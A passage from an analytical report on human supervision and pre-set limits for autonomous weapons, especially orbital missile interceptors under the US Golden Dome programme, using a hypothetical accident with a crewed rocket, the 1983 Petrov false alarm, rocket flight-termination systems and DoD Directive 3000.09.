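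Other members of the panel disagreed. Their report, the Eastport study, criticised the proposed designs for requiring too much central coordination. It recommended giving each group of weapons more independence, so that engineers could test the groups separately and the defence would survive if some of them failed. Parnas replied that the groups would still need to share data to track targets among decoys, and that testing the parts could not establish how the whole would behave. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took a view closer to Parnas's, concluding that the software might well fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war.

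Brilliant Pebbles, the programme's best-known interceptor design, gave interceptors the most independence. Each small interceptor would carry its own sensors and sit in a "life jacket", a satellite that would power and protect it until it fired. According to Stein and colleagues, one plan called for 4,600 interceptors. The government cancelled the project in 1993. Making interceptors independent addresses part of Parnas's argument about complexity, but it also makes them harder to supervise, because a supervisor has fewer central decisions to watch.

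Supporters also assumed a generous amount of time for interception. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller allowed 600 seconds from the launch of a Soviet SS-18 missile to the release of its last warhead. On that timeline, allowing 30 seconds for a human decision would enlarge the constellation by only about 12%. Stein and colleagues calculate that the missile's engines burn for 245 to 264 seconds, and point out that an interceptor arriving near the end of the 600 seconds would be too late to stop most of the warheads from being released.

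Parts of Parnas's argument have weakened, because programmers have since built very large systems that work, and flight tests can expose many faults. His point about specifications still applies to the interceptor that destroyed the crewed rocket. It contained no coding error for a test to find, and the engineers could have tested for a missing flight notice only if they had first thought of that possibility.

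### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a new Soviet network of missile-warning satellites. The system reported a launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the system had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

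By his own account, Petrov was only about half sure the alarm was false, but he had reasons to doubt it that did not come from the screen. Soviet officers expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He knew the satellites well and thought the military had put them into service too early. Ground radars, a separate check, showed nothing. Real warheads would have taken around half an hour to arrive, which left minutes for the radars to find them.

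The procedure also helped. Petrov's job was to report a warning, and no weapon would fire just because he hesitated. The interceptors, by contrast, would fire unless somebody stopped them. If Petrov had been supervising automatic boost-phase interceptors, they would have fired before the radars could show whether the warning was real.

Much of the story comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later, and it is doubtful that he alone prevented a nuclear war. His superiors had other information and would have had to make further decisions before any launch. The episode is better evidence that a supervisor can overrule a computer's high-confidence warning when there is time, independent evidence and no penalty for waiting. His superiors later reprimanded him for keeping an incomplete log.

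### Where Golden Dome stands

President Donald Trump revived plans for space-based interceptors in January 2025, when he ordered a shield against all forms of missile attack. The first goal of the programme, now called Golden Dome, has since been narrowed. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, described two stages on 17 September. By 2028, the Pentagon would connect mostly existing systems to defend against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. More advanced technology would follow by 2035.

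The 2028 version of Golden Dome may involve few or no working weapons in space. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests it could amount to the existing ground-based interceptors in Alaska, a few alterations and extra batteries around important sites. Cost estimates differ because they cover different systems. Guetlein's $185 billion is for the programme he is planning, while the CBO's $1.2 trillion over 20 years is for a shield that would fully meet the president's order. Scientific American reports that space-based interceptors account for 60% of the CBO's figure.

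The interceptors are still prototypes. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports Guetlein's description of the four "gates" in the competition to build them. Companies first settle the design and test components, then build something that can go into space, show that it works there, and finally show that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. The Pentagon would decide only after the fourth gate whether the weapons are affordable and whether companies can build them in large numbers. Each team that passes the second gate, which involves flight tests, will receive $126 million, and the fastest will get another $40 million.

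In August Guetlein said that all the competitors looked set to go forward, although he had not yet seen the results of the first milestone. But CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* says that the Pentagon eliminated SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the part of the competition covering software to control the network. It also cut Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace from work on firing an interceptor from a spacecraft. Officials reportedly thought these companies had performed too poorly at the first milestone. SpaceX is still competing to build the hardware.

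Funding is also uncertain. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, has warned that the programme may not receive enough, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said in November that work was continuing with funds the Pentagon had already committed.

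On 14 September Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, announced that the United States already has "on-orbit space control weapons" able to defend American forces. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, reports that Meink would not disclose their type, number or launch date, or say whether anyone had tested them. Hindustan Times' *US says it has weapons in orbit* explains that "space control" can mean anything from temporary jamming to permanent damage, and that Meink did not say whether the weapons' targets are in space or on Earth. The weapons may have nothing to do with missile defence, and no public information shows how autonomous they are. A Space Force spokesperson quoted in ABC News' *Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026) said they can serve "offensive and defensive purposes at the direction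 of combatant commands", which at least places their use within the chain of command.

### Who turns up the automation

In September, Guetlein described a slider that would move from full human control in peacetime towards automation as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would move it. Guetlein came closest to answering a month earlier, when he said he wanted to give "the warfighter" a choice of settings "from none to fully automated", but that term could mean a four-star commander or a captain on the night shift.

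Gopalaswamy and Dant also want to know which engagements the system would refuse, and what it would do with a track that might be a launch or debris.

The statutory chain of command gives only part of an answer, because it doesn't settle how far down the authority to increase automation extends or what evidence is needed to use it. The choice of command has also been shifting. ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome* reports that the task force preparing Golden Dome for use now answers to Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, while its predecessor belonged to Space Command. As of October, officials had not settled the roles of the programme's three main operations centres. Military Times' opinion article *The Golden Dome czar must get control of all US missile defense programs* (2026) adds that Guetlein cannot give orders to the services that own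 the existing weapons. Classified rules may fill some of these gaps, so the Pentagon may have answers that the public does not.

A slider also works badly against a decapitation strike, the attack that Golden Dome is supposed to handle first. The strike would be a surprise, so it would probably arrive while the system was still at its peacetime setting, and it would target the people with the authority to change that setting. This matters less for the ground-based interceptors of the first stage, which attack warheads during their long coast through space, when officers have many minutes to confer. It would matter much more for interceptors that must fire within about a minute of a missile's launch. The Pentagon would have to leave those on automatic in peacetime, delegate the decision to someone who is always at a console, or accept that they might miss the first missiles.

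The size of the constellation also limits the choice. Suppose the Pentagon buys 780 interceptors, which is enough if no time is spent deciding whether to fire. If a commander sets the system to require human approval and each decision takes 30 seconds, an interceptor will be within reach of only about 56% of launches. Commanders who notice this will be tempted to leave human approval off. So the people who decide how many satellites the Pentagon can afford, years before any crisis, partly decide whether human approval is practical.

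Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest learning from Israel's Home Front Command, which lets a radar detection trigger a public warning within seconds under rules written and rehearsed in advance. The comparison is useful but understates the harm of an error, since a false interception kills a crew, while a false siren only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Delegating too little can also be a failure. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that drones flew over a US base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023 while nobody had the authority to act.

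The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that, at machine speed, "governance is whatever was specified before the crisis". It recommends naming, in advance, one authority who can order or override automated decisions in an emergency and must answer for them. It also recommends that each system record what it observed, the options it scored and its software version. Such a record could not have saved the crewed rocket, but it would show who, if anyone, had raised the level of automation that morning.

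### Stopping a shot, stopping the constellation and undoing the harm

A supervisor who fails to prevent the first interceptor from firing may still be able to divert it. A kill vehicle has to manoeuvre hard to hit its target, and the designs that Kleppner and colleagues modelled received almost continuous updates in flight. A command to turn aside could use the same link. If targets are equally likely to lie anywhere within the interceptor's 480 km reach, the average flight is 320 km and lasts 80 seconds. That is far more than the 28 seconds the operator needed in the earlier air-defence battery example, and diverting the interceptor requires no extra satellites. But it wastes the interceptor, and relying on it changes the default, so that the rocket's crew dies if the link fails or the operator can't decide. The Pentagon has published too little about its designs to show whether they include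 such a command.

Stopping the whole constellation after a mistake is usually easier. At the invented rate of 300 civilian launches a year used earlier, the next rocket would rise about 29 hours later on average, which is long enough to order every satellite to hold fire. A commander might still hesitate, because switching off the constellation during a crisis removes the country's protection against a real attack. There would also be much less time if an enemy launched rockets deliberately. Stein and colleagues suggest that China could regularly launch cheap research rockets that resemble missiles to make the defender use up its interceptors. This trick would work better against a more automatic system.

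Both kinds of stop depend on a radio link. A signal takes about a thousandth of a second to reach a satellite 300 km overhead, and about a quarter of a second to travel up to a relay in the much higher geostationary orbit and back down. For weapons near the Earth, people and procedures account for nearly all the delay. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* is therefore mistaken about these weapons when it argues that a "massive light-time delay" makes live human control of satellites impossible. The article is more convincing about jamming, since an enemy who blocks the link can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one, which then has to rely on a pre-set permission for what it may do.

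Operators cannot undo a collision. Wreckage from a rocket hit during its boost phase would mostly fall back to Earth, possibly on people along its path, even if the shot was justified. Kleppner and colleagues calculate that a warhead on its way from North Korea to Alaska might land in Russia if an interceptor hit its booster at the last safe moment, because the hit would stop the engine without necessarily destroying the warhead. Debris from a destroyed satellite can last longer, threatening other spacecraft for years.

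Escalation is harder to predict. The government whose astronauts had died would have to decide whether their deaths were an accident or the start of a war, and it might attack other interceptors before it knew. Stein and colleagues list Russian and Chinese lasers and anti-satellite weapons that could be used in such an attack. At this point a human supervisor would have time to help by halting the constellation, telephoning the other government and handing over the flight records. The space liability treaties may provide compensation later, but they would not help in the first hour.

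### Whether supervision is still possible

The optimistic case rests partly on giving operators more time to decide. More interceptors, faster interceptors or better sensors can all do this, and liquid-fuel missiles allow 50 seconds more than solid-fuel ones. A diversion command would give the operator a second chance to intervene. Holding fire would not necessarily mean losing a city, because other interceptors can still try to stop the warhead while it coasts through space. However, the American Physical Society rates the ability of current US systems to stop intercontinental missiles as low. Most launches will also come one at a time in peacetime, when an operator could already know which civilian flights are due.

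The attacker, however, controls much of the timing. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that a missile could burn out in 100 seconds with only about 5% more weight. Under the American Physical Society's detection times, an interceptor would then have 50 seconds to fly if no time were spent on a human decision, and the simple formula gives about 4,500 interceptors to stop one missile. A 30-second decision would leave 20 seconds and raise the number to about 28,000, nearly three times the number of satellites in SpaceX's Starlink network. In a large attack, Gopalaswamy and Dant point out, a person would have no time to consider each shot.

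So one of Guetlein's two settings is more demanding than the other. A person could probably approve or divert a shot at a single, slow-burning rocket if the Pentagon bought enough satellites and gave the operator information the weapon lacked. Against fast missiles or a large salvo, a person could realistically decide only whether to let the system fight, and would have to decide before the fight began. The crewed rocket was the easier case because it flew alone and its company had announced the launch. An operator who could divert the interceptors and see the launch pad live might have saved it, but one who saw only the interceptors' own display would probably have let them fire, however much time there was.

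## Control set in advance: limits, permissions and shut-off devices

Control set in advance consists of the limits and rules that people fix before they activate a system. In the interceptor case, the operator had only seconds to save the crewed rocket, but the people who set up the constellation had months in which they could have called the launch company, redrawn the map or capped the number of shots. Against fast missiles, control set in advance may be the only kind a person can realistically have, so it matters whether it still works when the objective is wrong.

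### What people can fix beforehand

The most dependable limits are physical. Wood (2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*) points out that a weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits exist only in software or in orders, and commanders can use them to keep a weapon out of situations it handles badly. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations, and so cannot reliably tell a tank from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving their machines.

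The table applies the main devices to the hypothetical accident.

| Device | How it works | Effect in the hypothetical accident | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area limit | Software ignores launches outside listed places | Saves the rocket if somebody excludes the commercial pad | An enemy launches from the excluded area |
| Time limit | The weapon is active only between set hours | None, because the rocket flew while the commander wanted the system on | An attack comes outside those hours |
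| Target type | Software attacks only objects with certain features | None, unless the sensors can recognise a civilian rocket in time | An enemy imitates a civilian rocket |
| Cap on shots | The weapon locks after a set number until somebody resets it | The crew dies, but a cap of one protects the next rocket | An enemy uses up the cap with cheap rockets |
| Expiring permission | The weapon switches off unless somebody renews its authority to fire | Saves the rocket if renewal includes checking the table of notified flights | Renewal becomes a formality, or jamming blocks it |
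| Locked automation levels | Only a named officer can move the weapon from human approval to automatic fire | Helps if the officer first asks what else is flying | Nobody can reach the officer, or nobody lowers the level afterwards |
| Self-neutralisation | The weapon permanently disables itself after a set time | None, because the rocket flew during the crisis | The mechanism breaks, or disarms the weapon too early |
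| Shut-off command | An operator orders the weapon to stop | Available, but the operator did not use it | The command comes too late or never arrives |

Commanders can also set a weapon to fire only at attacks above a certain size. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet warning in 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, too few for an American first strike. A rule that the interceptors fire only when at least two rockets rise within a minute would have spared the crewed rocket, which flew alone. But it would also let a single nuclear missile through, so a government that fears a small nuclear power more than a large one would probably reject it.

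An expiring permission protects against a broken radio link because the weapon turns off when no renewal arrives, but it is hard to choose how long the permission should last. If it is renewed every 24 hours and the link fails at a random moment, the constellation stays armed for another 12 hours on average, and nobody can stop it. At the rate of 300 civilian launches a year used earlier, about 0.4 civilian rockets would launch in that time. Hourly renewal reduces that number to about 0.02, but an enemy who wants to switch off the defence then needs to jam the link for only an hour instead of a day.

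Expiry also helps with locked automation levels. During a crisis, an officer has an urgent reason to switch the interceptors to automatic fire, but nobody has an equally urgent reason to switch them back. If the higher level lapses after six hours, the officer has to justify it again. The officer could use each renewal to check which civilian flights are due, but may stop checking after many renewals.

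Self-neutralisation disables weapons that outlast the reason for using them. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. It also requires a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A flat battery is a good backup because it doesn't depend on any part working. An interceptor could similarly vent its fuel at the end of its service life, so that a forgotten satellite could not fire years later under an old specification.

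Designers of any weapon with a shut-off command must also decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it stops, an enemy can disable it by jamming, but if it continues, jamming leaves it armed and unsupervised. For the drone approaching the depot, stopping is usually the better choice, because the armed force can send another drone tomorrow. But an enemy would probably jam a missile defence system's link just before an attack, when stopping would do the most damage.

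### The rocket that destroys itself

Space rockets already carry a device that can destroy them according to rules written beforehand. Large rockets have long carried explosive charges so that a range officer on the ground could destroy one that veered towards people. According to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, the officer had only about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, because the command itself took time to send. A mistake could destroy a rocket needlessly.

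Autonomous flight termination gives this job to software aboard the rocket. A SpaceX Falcon 9 first flew with such a system in February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2017), and Mobility Engineering reports that US federal launch sites were to require one from 2025. In the design described in slides from NASA (2021), two units each take the rocket's position and speed from several sensors, such as satellite navigation and motion sensors, and check them against the mission's rules. If the rocket breaks a rule, either unit can destroy it. A typical rule concerns where the wreckage would land if the engines stopped at that moment.

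Engineers drew these types of rule from human range officers' decades of experience. NASA tested an early version of the software on a small research rocket in New Mexico in April 2006, with two processors running different sets of rules. Engineers had written one set so that a normal flight would trigger nothing, which allowed them to test for false alarms. People still check that the unit holds the right rules on launch day, confirm that the range is clear, judge the weather and review the data afterwards, according to slides from the United Nations space office (UNOOSA, 2019).

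Rules written beforehand can still fail. The Japanese company Space One lost its first Kairos rocket in March 2024, five seconds after lift-off. Space.com's *3rd time’s the charm?* reports that the termination system detected less speed and thrust than expected. Gizmodo attributes the loss to anomalous flight settings, which suggests that the fault lay partly in values people had chosen before the flight.

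The third Kairos rocket destroyed itself on 5 March 2026, 69 seconds after lift-off and 29 km above the Pacific. Space One had found no significant abnormality in the flight or the equipment up to that point, according to Telegraph India's *Japan’s Space One rocket self-destructs after lift-off, third Kairos launch attempt fails*. sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026) describes the explanation the company published in August. Static electricity had probably built up on the rocket's body. Electrical noise from it entered a cable between the control unit and the device that fires the first stage's explosives. The noise reset the communication software, which briefly cut the link. The safety system then destroyed the rocket, because it was set to do so if it might later lose the ability. Space One plans to remove the static, protect the equipment against noise and change how the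 software resets.

The brief loss of contact was a fault, but the unit was following its instructions when it destroyed the rocket. A second, working unit could not prevent this, because either unit can act alone. Suppose each unit fails to act when needed once in 100 flights and acts wrongly once in 1,000, and their errors are independent. Together they miss a dangerous rocket once in 10,000 flights (1/100 × 1/100), but they destroy a good one about once in 500. A weapon designer who worried more about wrongful attacks could require both units to agree before firing. Wrongful attacks would then fall to one in a million, and missed targets would rise to about one in 50.

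Those figures no longer hold if the units share a source of error. Two interceptor computers that use the same incomplete table will both classify an unlisted crewed rocket as a target every time. Wood recommends combining several kinds of sensor to make identification more reliable, which is sound advice for telling tanks from bulldozers. In the interceptor case, however, every sensor had already measured the rocket's path correctly, and the error came from the table.

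Deciding when to destroy a rocket in flight is easier than deciding when to fire a weapon, in several ways. Destroying an uncrewed rocket over a cleared stretch of sea is expensive and destroys its satellites, but it should kill nobody, so engineers can choose destruction whenever they are in doubt. A missile-defence system has no such safe choice, because firing may kill astronauts and holding fire may lead to the loss of a city. The flight software also tracks a single rocket whose planned path it already holds, and it estimates the danger to people below, which is very close to what its designers care about. A missile-defence system has to estimate what an unknown party intends. The rocket's owner also wants the safety system to work, whereas an attacker studies a weapon's rules to get round them.

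Having a crew aboard removes the most important of these advantages. A momentary loss of contact is a poor reason to destroy a rocket carrying astronauts. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that the ordinary requirements protect the public, and that NASA must add to them to protect the crew.

### What "meaningful human control" was supposed to mean

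Launch engineers could replace the range officer without much philosophical argument, but people have argued for over a decade about whether rules written beforehand count as human control of weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British policy by the campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. The group's Richard Moyes called for such control "over individual attacks", and most of the later dispute is about those three words. If they mean that a person must judge each strike as it happens, limits set beforehand are not enough.

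Horowitz and Scharre found two schools of thought on meaningful human control. One treats it as a way of designing and using weapons so that they comply with the existing laws of war. The other treats it as an extra requirement, so that a weapon without it should be illegal even if it complies with every existing rule. They proposed three components of meaningful human control: people make informed, conscious decisions to use the weapon; they have enough information to ensure that its use is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible. The interceptors' commander made a conscious decision but did not know that a crewed launch was due, so the constellation would probably not meet this standard.

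Diplomats have since changed the wording without settling the dispute. Wood notes that the United Nations expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In November 2026, governments gave the group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. It is concerned that users cannot easily predict or limit what such weapons will do, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The interceptors target rockets, so they would probably be restricted rather than banned, even though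 this rocket had people in it.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account, which Wood summarises. Under its tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Under its tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to a proper moral understanding by at least one relevant person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that the laws of war require or adapt to morally important changes around them.

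The interceptors clearly fail the tracking condition too, because nothing in the software could respond to the presence of a crew, which was an overwhelming reason to hold fire. Tracing is harder to judge, because it would require at least one person who understood that a missing line in the table would turn a crewed rocket into a target. The programme manager may have understood this, but the commander may never have heard of it.

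### A scale of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject a single standard for every weapon. They want people to keep three roles: preventing a weapon's errors from causing unlawful harm, remaining open to criminal responsibility, and making the moral decisions about life and death. How much control this takes depends on the weapon and its surroundings. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

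1. A person selects the targets and starts every attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets for a mission that people defined beforehand, with no further human involvement.

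By default, every weapon would need level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions through "bridge rules", which are if-then statements about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as shells and missiles, and operates in an orderly enough setting, then level 4 would be enough. This would permit guns like the Phalanx. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as long searches for targets or learned behaviour, would make the requirement stricter again.

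In principle, the interceptors were a good candidate for level 4 when only missiles flew from the listed region. Once a company began launching crews from there, the setting was no longer orderly and the exception should have lapsed. Tying permission to facts that somebody can check is a real strength of the model. But the default would then require a person to choose each target, and in the boost phase that means either adding many more satellites or accepting that some missiles will be missed. Amoroso and Tamburrini also admit that supervision at level 4 can become an illusion as weapons get faster, and the interceptors' operator was already supervising at that level.

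They reject level 5 as incompatible with meaningful human control. They call autonomy within preset limits "boxed autonomy" and consider it insufficient unless the box is so small, in space and time, that people have in effect chosen the targets. Their main reason is that conditions change after activation. Israel's Harpy can search an area for up to nine hours, during which an enemy might move a radar next to a school. An early version of the British Brimstone missile worked only by searching for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by its user. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

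### The case for control before activation

Wood thinks that demanding control over individual attacks amounts to "a ban in disguise". Many missile defences already work without a person approving or watching each shot. Anti-tank mines and long-range artillery also strike after their users can no longer stop them. Wood argues that all of these weapons would be morally suspect if people lost control whenever time passed between their decision and the strike.

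Wood argues that control lies in what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", where people write the rules, and need not extend to what he calls the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. On this view, machines execute processes and do not decide anything, so what matters is whether the person using one understands it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and to narrow the possible results. A weapon that passes this test is "will-extending". A soldier who orders a suitable weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square has willed each of those strikes. By contrast, an officer who approves whatever a targeting program recommends may be "will-offloading", even though a human signs every order.

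Wood replies to the tracking condition with the example of a thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels and adjusts the office temperature to suit. The owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and the cold could make him ill. The thermostat cannot respond to this reason for keeping the room warm. Wood says the owner still controls the thermostat, even if the owner could change the setting only early that morning. On his account, the owner has forgotten a duty to the colleague. Likewise, a person who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence.

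Wood acknowledges that the argument assumes armed forces act in good faith and their weapons do not keep learning in the field. Wood also acknowledges that it does not justify using any particular weapon, since a weapon that its users control may still be too unpredictable to use lawfully.

### When the limits contain the mistake

Wood shows that control can exist without live supervision. But negligent settings still count as control on this account, so a weapon can be under meaningful human control while it carries out a terrible mistake. The interceptors might well meet this standard, because people chose the region, the path and the exception for notified flights, and the weapon did what they had chosen. If so, the standard helps to establish that people were in charge, which matters for blame, but an armed force could meet it in full and still cause the accident.

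Wood could answer that the users were not competent. A commander who did not know that the weapon would treat an unlisted crewed rocket as a target could not foresee what it would do, and so was not extending their will to that result. This is a fair answer, but in the interceptor case the relevant knowledge was divided among several people, unlike in Wood's examples. The thermostat's one owner sets the temperature and knows about the visitor. In the armed force, the programme manager knew how the table worked, the office that received the flight notice knew about the launch, and the commander activated the weapon. Each could be competent at their own job while nobody could foresee the accident. Wood acknowledges that control over weapons is sometimes distributed, but does not explain how to combine what several people know.

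Wood also argues that more detailed limits bring a weapon closer to its user's intentions. That holds when the written objective matches those intentions, but when it doesn't, extra detail can make the weapon carry out the mistake more reliably. The crewed rocket would still have met every condition for firing if engineers had narrowed the interceptors' path limits, added a second sensor to confirm the rocket's heading and raised the required confidence.

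Limits would have helped only if they did not depend on the mistaken belief that the table was complete. A cap of one shot would have prevented a second, whatever the reason the first was wrong. A launch regulator could have drawn an exclusion zone around the commercial pad, using knowledge that the weapon's planners lacked. If renewing the permission to fire had required a call to the office that receives flight notices, somebody might have found the missing notice. All three limits are crude, and an attacker could exploit each of them.

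Live supervision was still not the better safeguard in the interceptor case, because the operator was watching a display that reproduced the same error. Just Security argues that a commander's limits can do more than a last-minute intervention, but warns that commanders rarely know everything about how a system will perform. Here the armed force already had the flight notice, so a check before activation had far more time to find it than the operator did. Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection would apply if, an hour after the commander activated the constellation, the company had moved its launch to an earlier time. No check before activation could have revealed that change. Somebody would have had to receive the news, understand what it meant for the weapon and still be able to switch the weapon off.

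## Who must answer for what under present military rules

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires the armed service that owns a weapon to watch for changes in its design or "operational environment" that call for new tests. If the interceptors had belonged to the United States, the opening of a commercial launch pad in the listed region should have led to new tests. But the service has to coordinate this work with the Pentagon's research chief and director of operational testing, who have matching duties. An investigator might easily establish that nobody had done the job and still be unsure who should have started it.

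Duties like these show whom an inquiry could reasonably question, though not whom a court could convict.

### Directive 3000.09, role by role

The table sets the directive's main duties beside the hypothetical accident.

| Role | Duty under the directive | Bearing on the hypothetical accident |
|---|---|---|
| Armed service developing the weapon | Design it so that people can exercise judgment over the use of force, and keep failures rare and limited | Answers for a design in which one missing notice makes a crewed rocket a target |
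| Testers | Check that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt | Would have found the problem only by testing a civilian launch with its notice missing |
| Senior reviewers | Approve the weapon before formal development and again before use | Should have asked how the design protects people who aren't targets |
| Lawyers | Review the weapon's legality at both stages | Could honestly have cleared a weapon meant for missiles |
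| Combatant commander | Use the weapon with appropriate care and only in ways that fit its design, testing and approval | Needed to know what the table of notified flights could miss |
| Operator | Act with appropriate care and follow the rules of engagement and the laws of war | Had an abort command, but a display that repeated the error |

The senior review had the best chance of catching the problem. It happens twice, before formal development and again before fielding, when the weapon enters operational use. The Pentagon's policy chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief for the first review and the acquisition chief for the second. They must verify that the weapon's way of choosing targets accounts for risks to "non-targets". Before fielding, they must also verify that a system exists to monitor changes in the weapon's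 "data inputs". The table of notified flights was such an input, and a reviewer who asked who kept it up to date would have learned whether anyone was assigned to do so.

The directive is vaguer about how much risk is acceptable. It requires the department to reduce the chance of an unintended engagement to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and it says this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The research chief oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so an official would at least have been answerable for an error rate of 1 in 10,000 civilian launches.

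The table omits contractors because the directive binds only the department's own organisations. A company's duties come from its contract, and its programmers answer to the company. The directive sets no penalties. An officer who neglects a duty it assigns has broken department policy, but any punishment would have to come from military discipline or criminal law.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

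Supervised autonomous weapons like the Phalanx are exempt from review by the three senior reviewers when they defend a base or a crewed ship against very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people.

The interceptors are a borderline case, but the better reading is that the review would apply to them, because the exemption is for "local defense" and a constellation that guards a whole country from orbit is hardly local. A programme manager who wanted to avoid the review could still point out that an operator supervises the interceptors, that missiles are equipment, and that the exemption extends to networked weapons some distance from the base they protect. The service would probably make the judgement itself at first, and the department's working group on autonomous weapons advises on such questions only when asked.

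Even when the review applies, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it if there is an urgent military need. A government rushing interceptors into orbit during a crisis could plausibly claim one.

The review also starts fairly late. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the directive does not regulate research, experiments or prototypes, so the companies building prototype orbital interceptors for Golden Dome may not have reached the first review. The Pentagon could not use this exemption to put a prototype into service without review, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding, even of a weapon from a prototyping project.

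### Judgment without a human in the loop

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for the 2023 edition, says the omission was intentional. Yet in June 2026 a Defense Department official said that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

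The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz takes this to mean that a person makes an informed decision before anyone uses force, and is accountable for it. One of his examples is a future missile for use where communications have failed. A commander authorises the attack and an operator launches the missile, which then finds its own target with image-recognition software. Nobody can call it back. Horowitz argues that the commander and the operator have each exercised judgment, just as they do with today's radar-guided missiles, and that the new missile only has a more advanced way of finding its target.

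A harder example is an uncrewed aircraft that hunts enemy bombers and launches missiles when it identifies one. Horowitz holds the commander who sent it responsible for its use of force. An autonomous tank would need much more human oversight because it could meet more varied targets and situations. Horowitz thinks autonomous weapons are generally easier to use responsibly when the battlefield is "cleaner". By that test, opening the launch pad made the interceptors harder to use responsibly.

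On this account, the commander who activated the constellation is accountable for the crewed rocket. Such a simple answer is useful because officers know in advance who will have to explain a disaster. But the decision is supposed to be informed, and this commander did not know about the crewed launch. Perhaps the commander should have asked what else was flying, or the staff who received the notice should have passed it on. The directive cannot settle this because it does not define "appropriate". Just Security notes that there is no agreed definition, and that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

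Just Security also describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones start searching for them one by one. If the drones then violate the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation is responsible. The Pentagon could make this clearer by stating how long such an approval lasts and what ends it.

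The United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which Horowitz thinks implies closer supervision than many ordinary guided weapons receive. But in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Officials who promise a human in the loop for other weapons may expose their own operators to blame. After an accident, the public will look for the person who approved the attack and may wrongly identify an operator who could only have aborted it.

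### What changed in 2026

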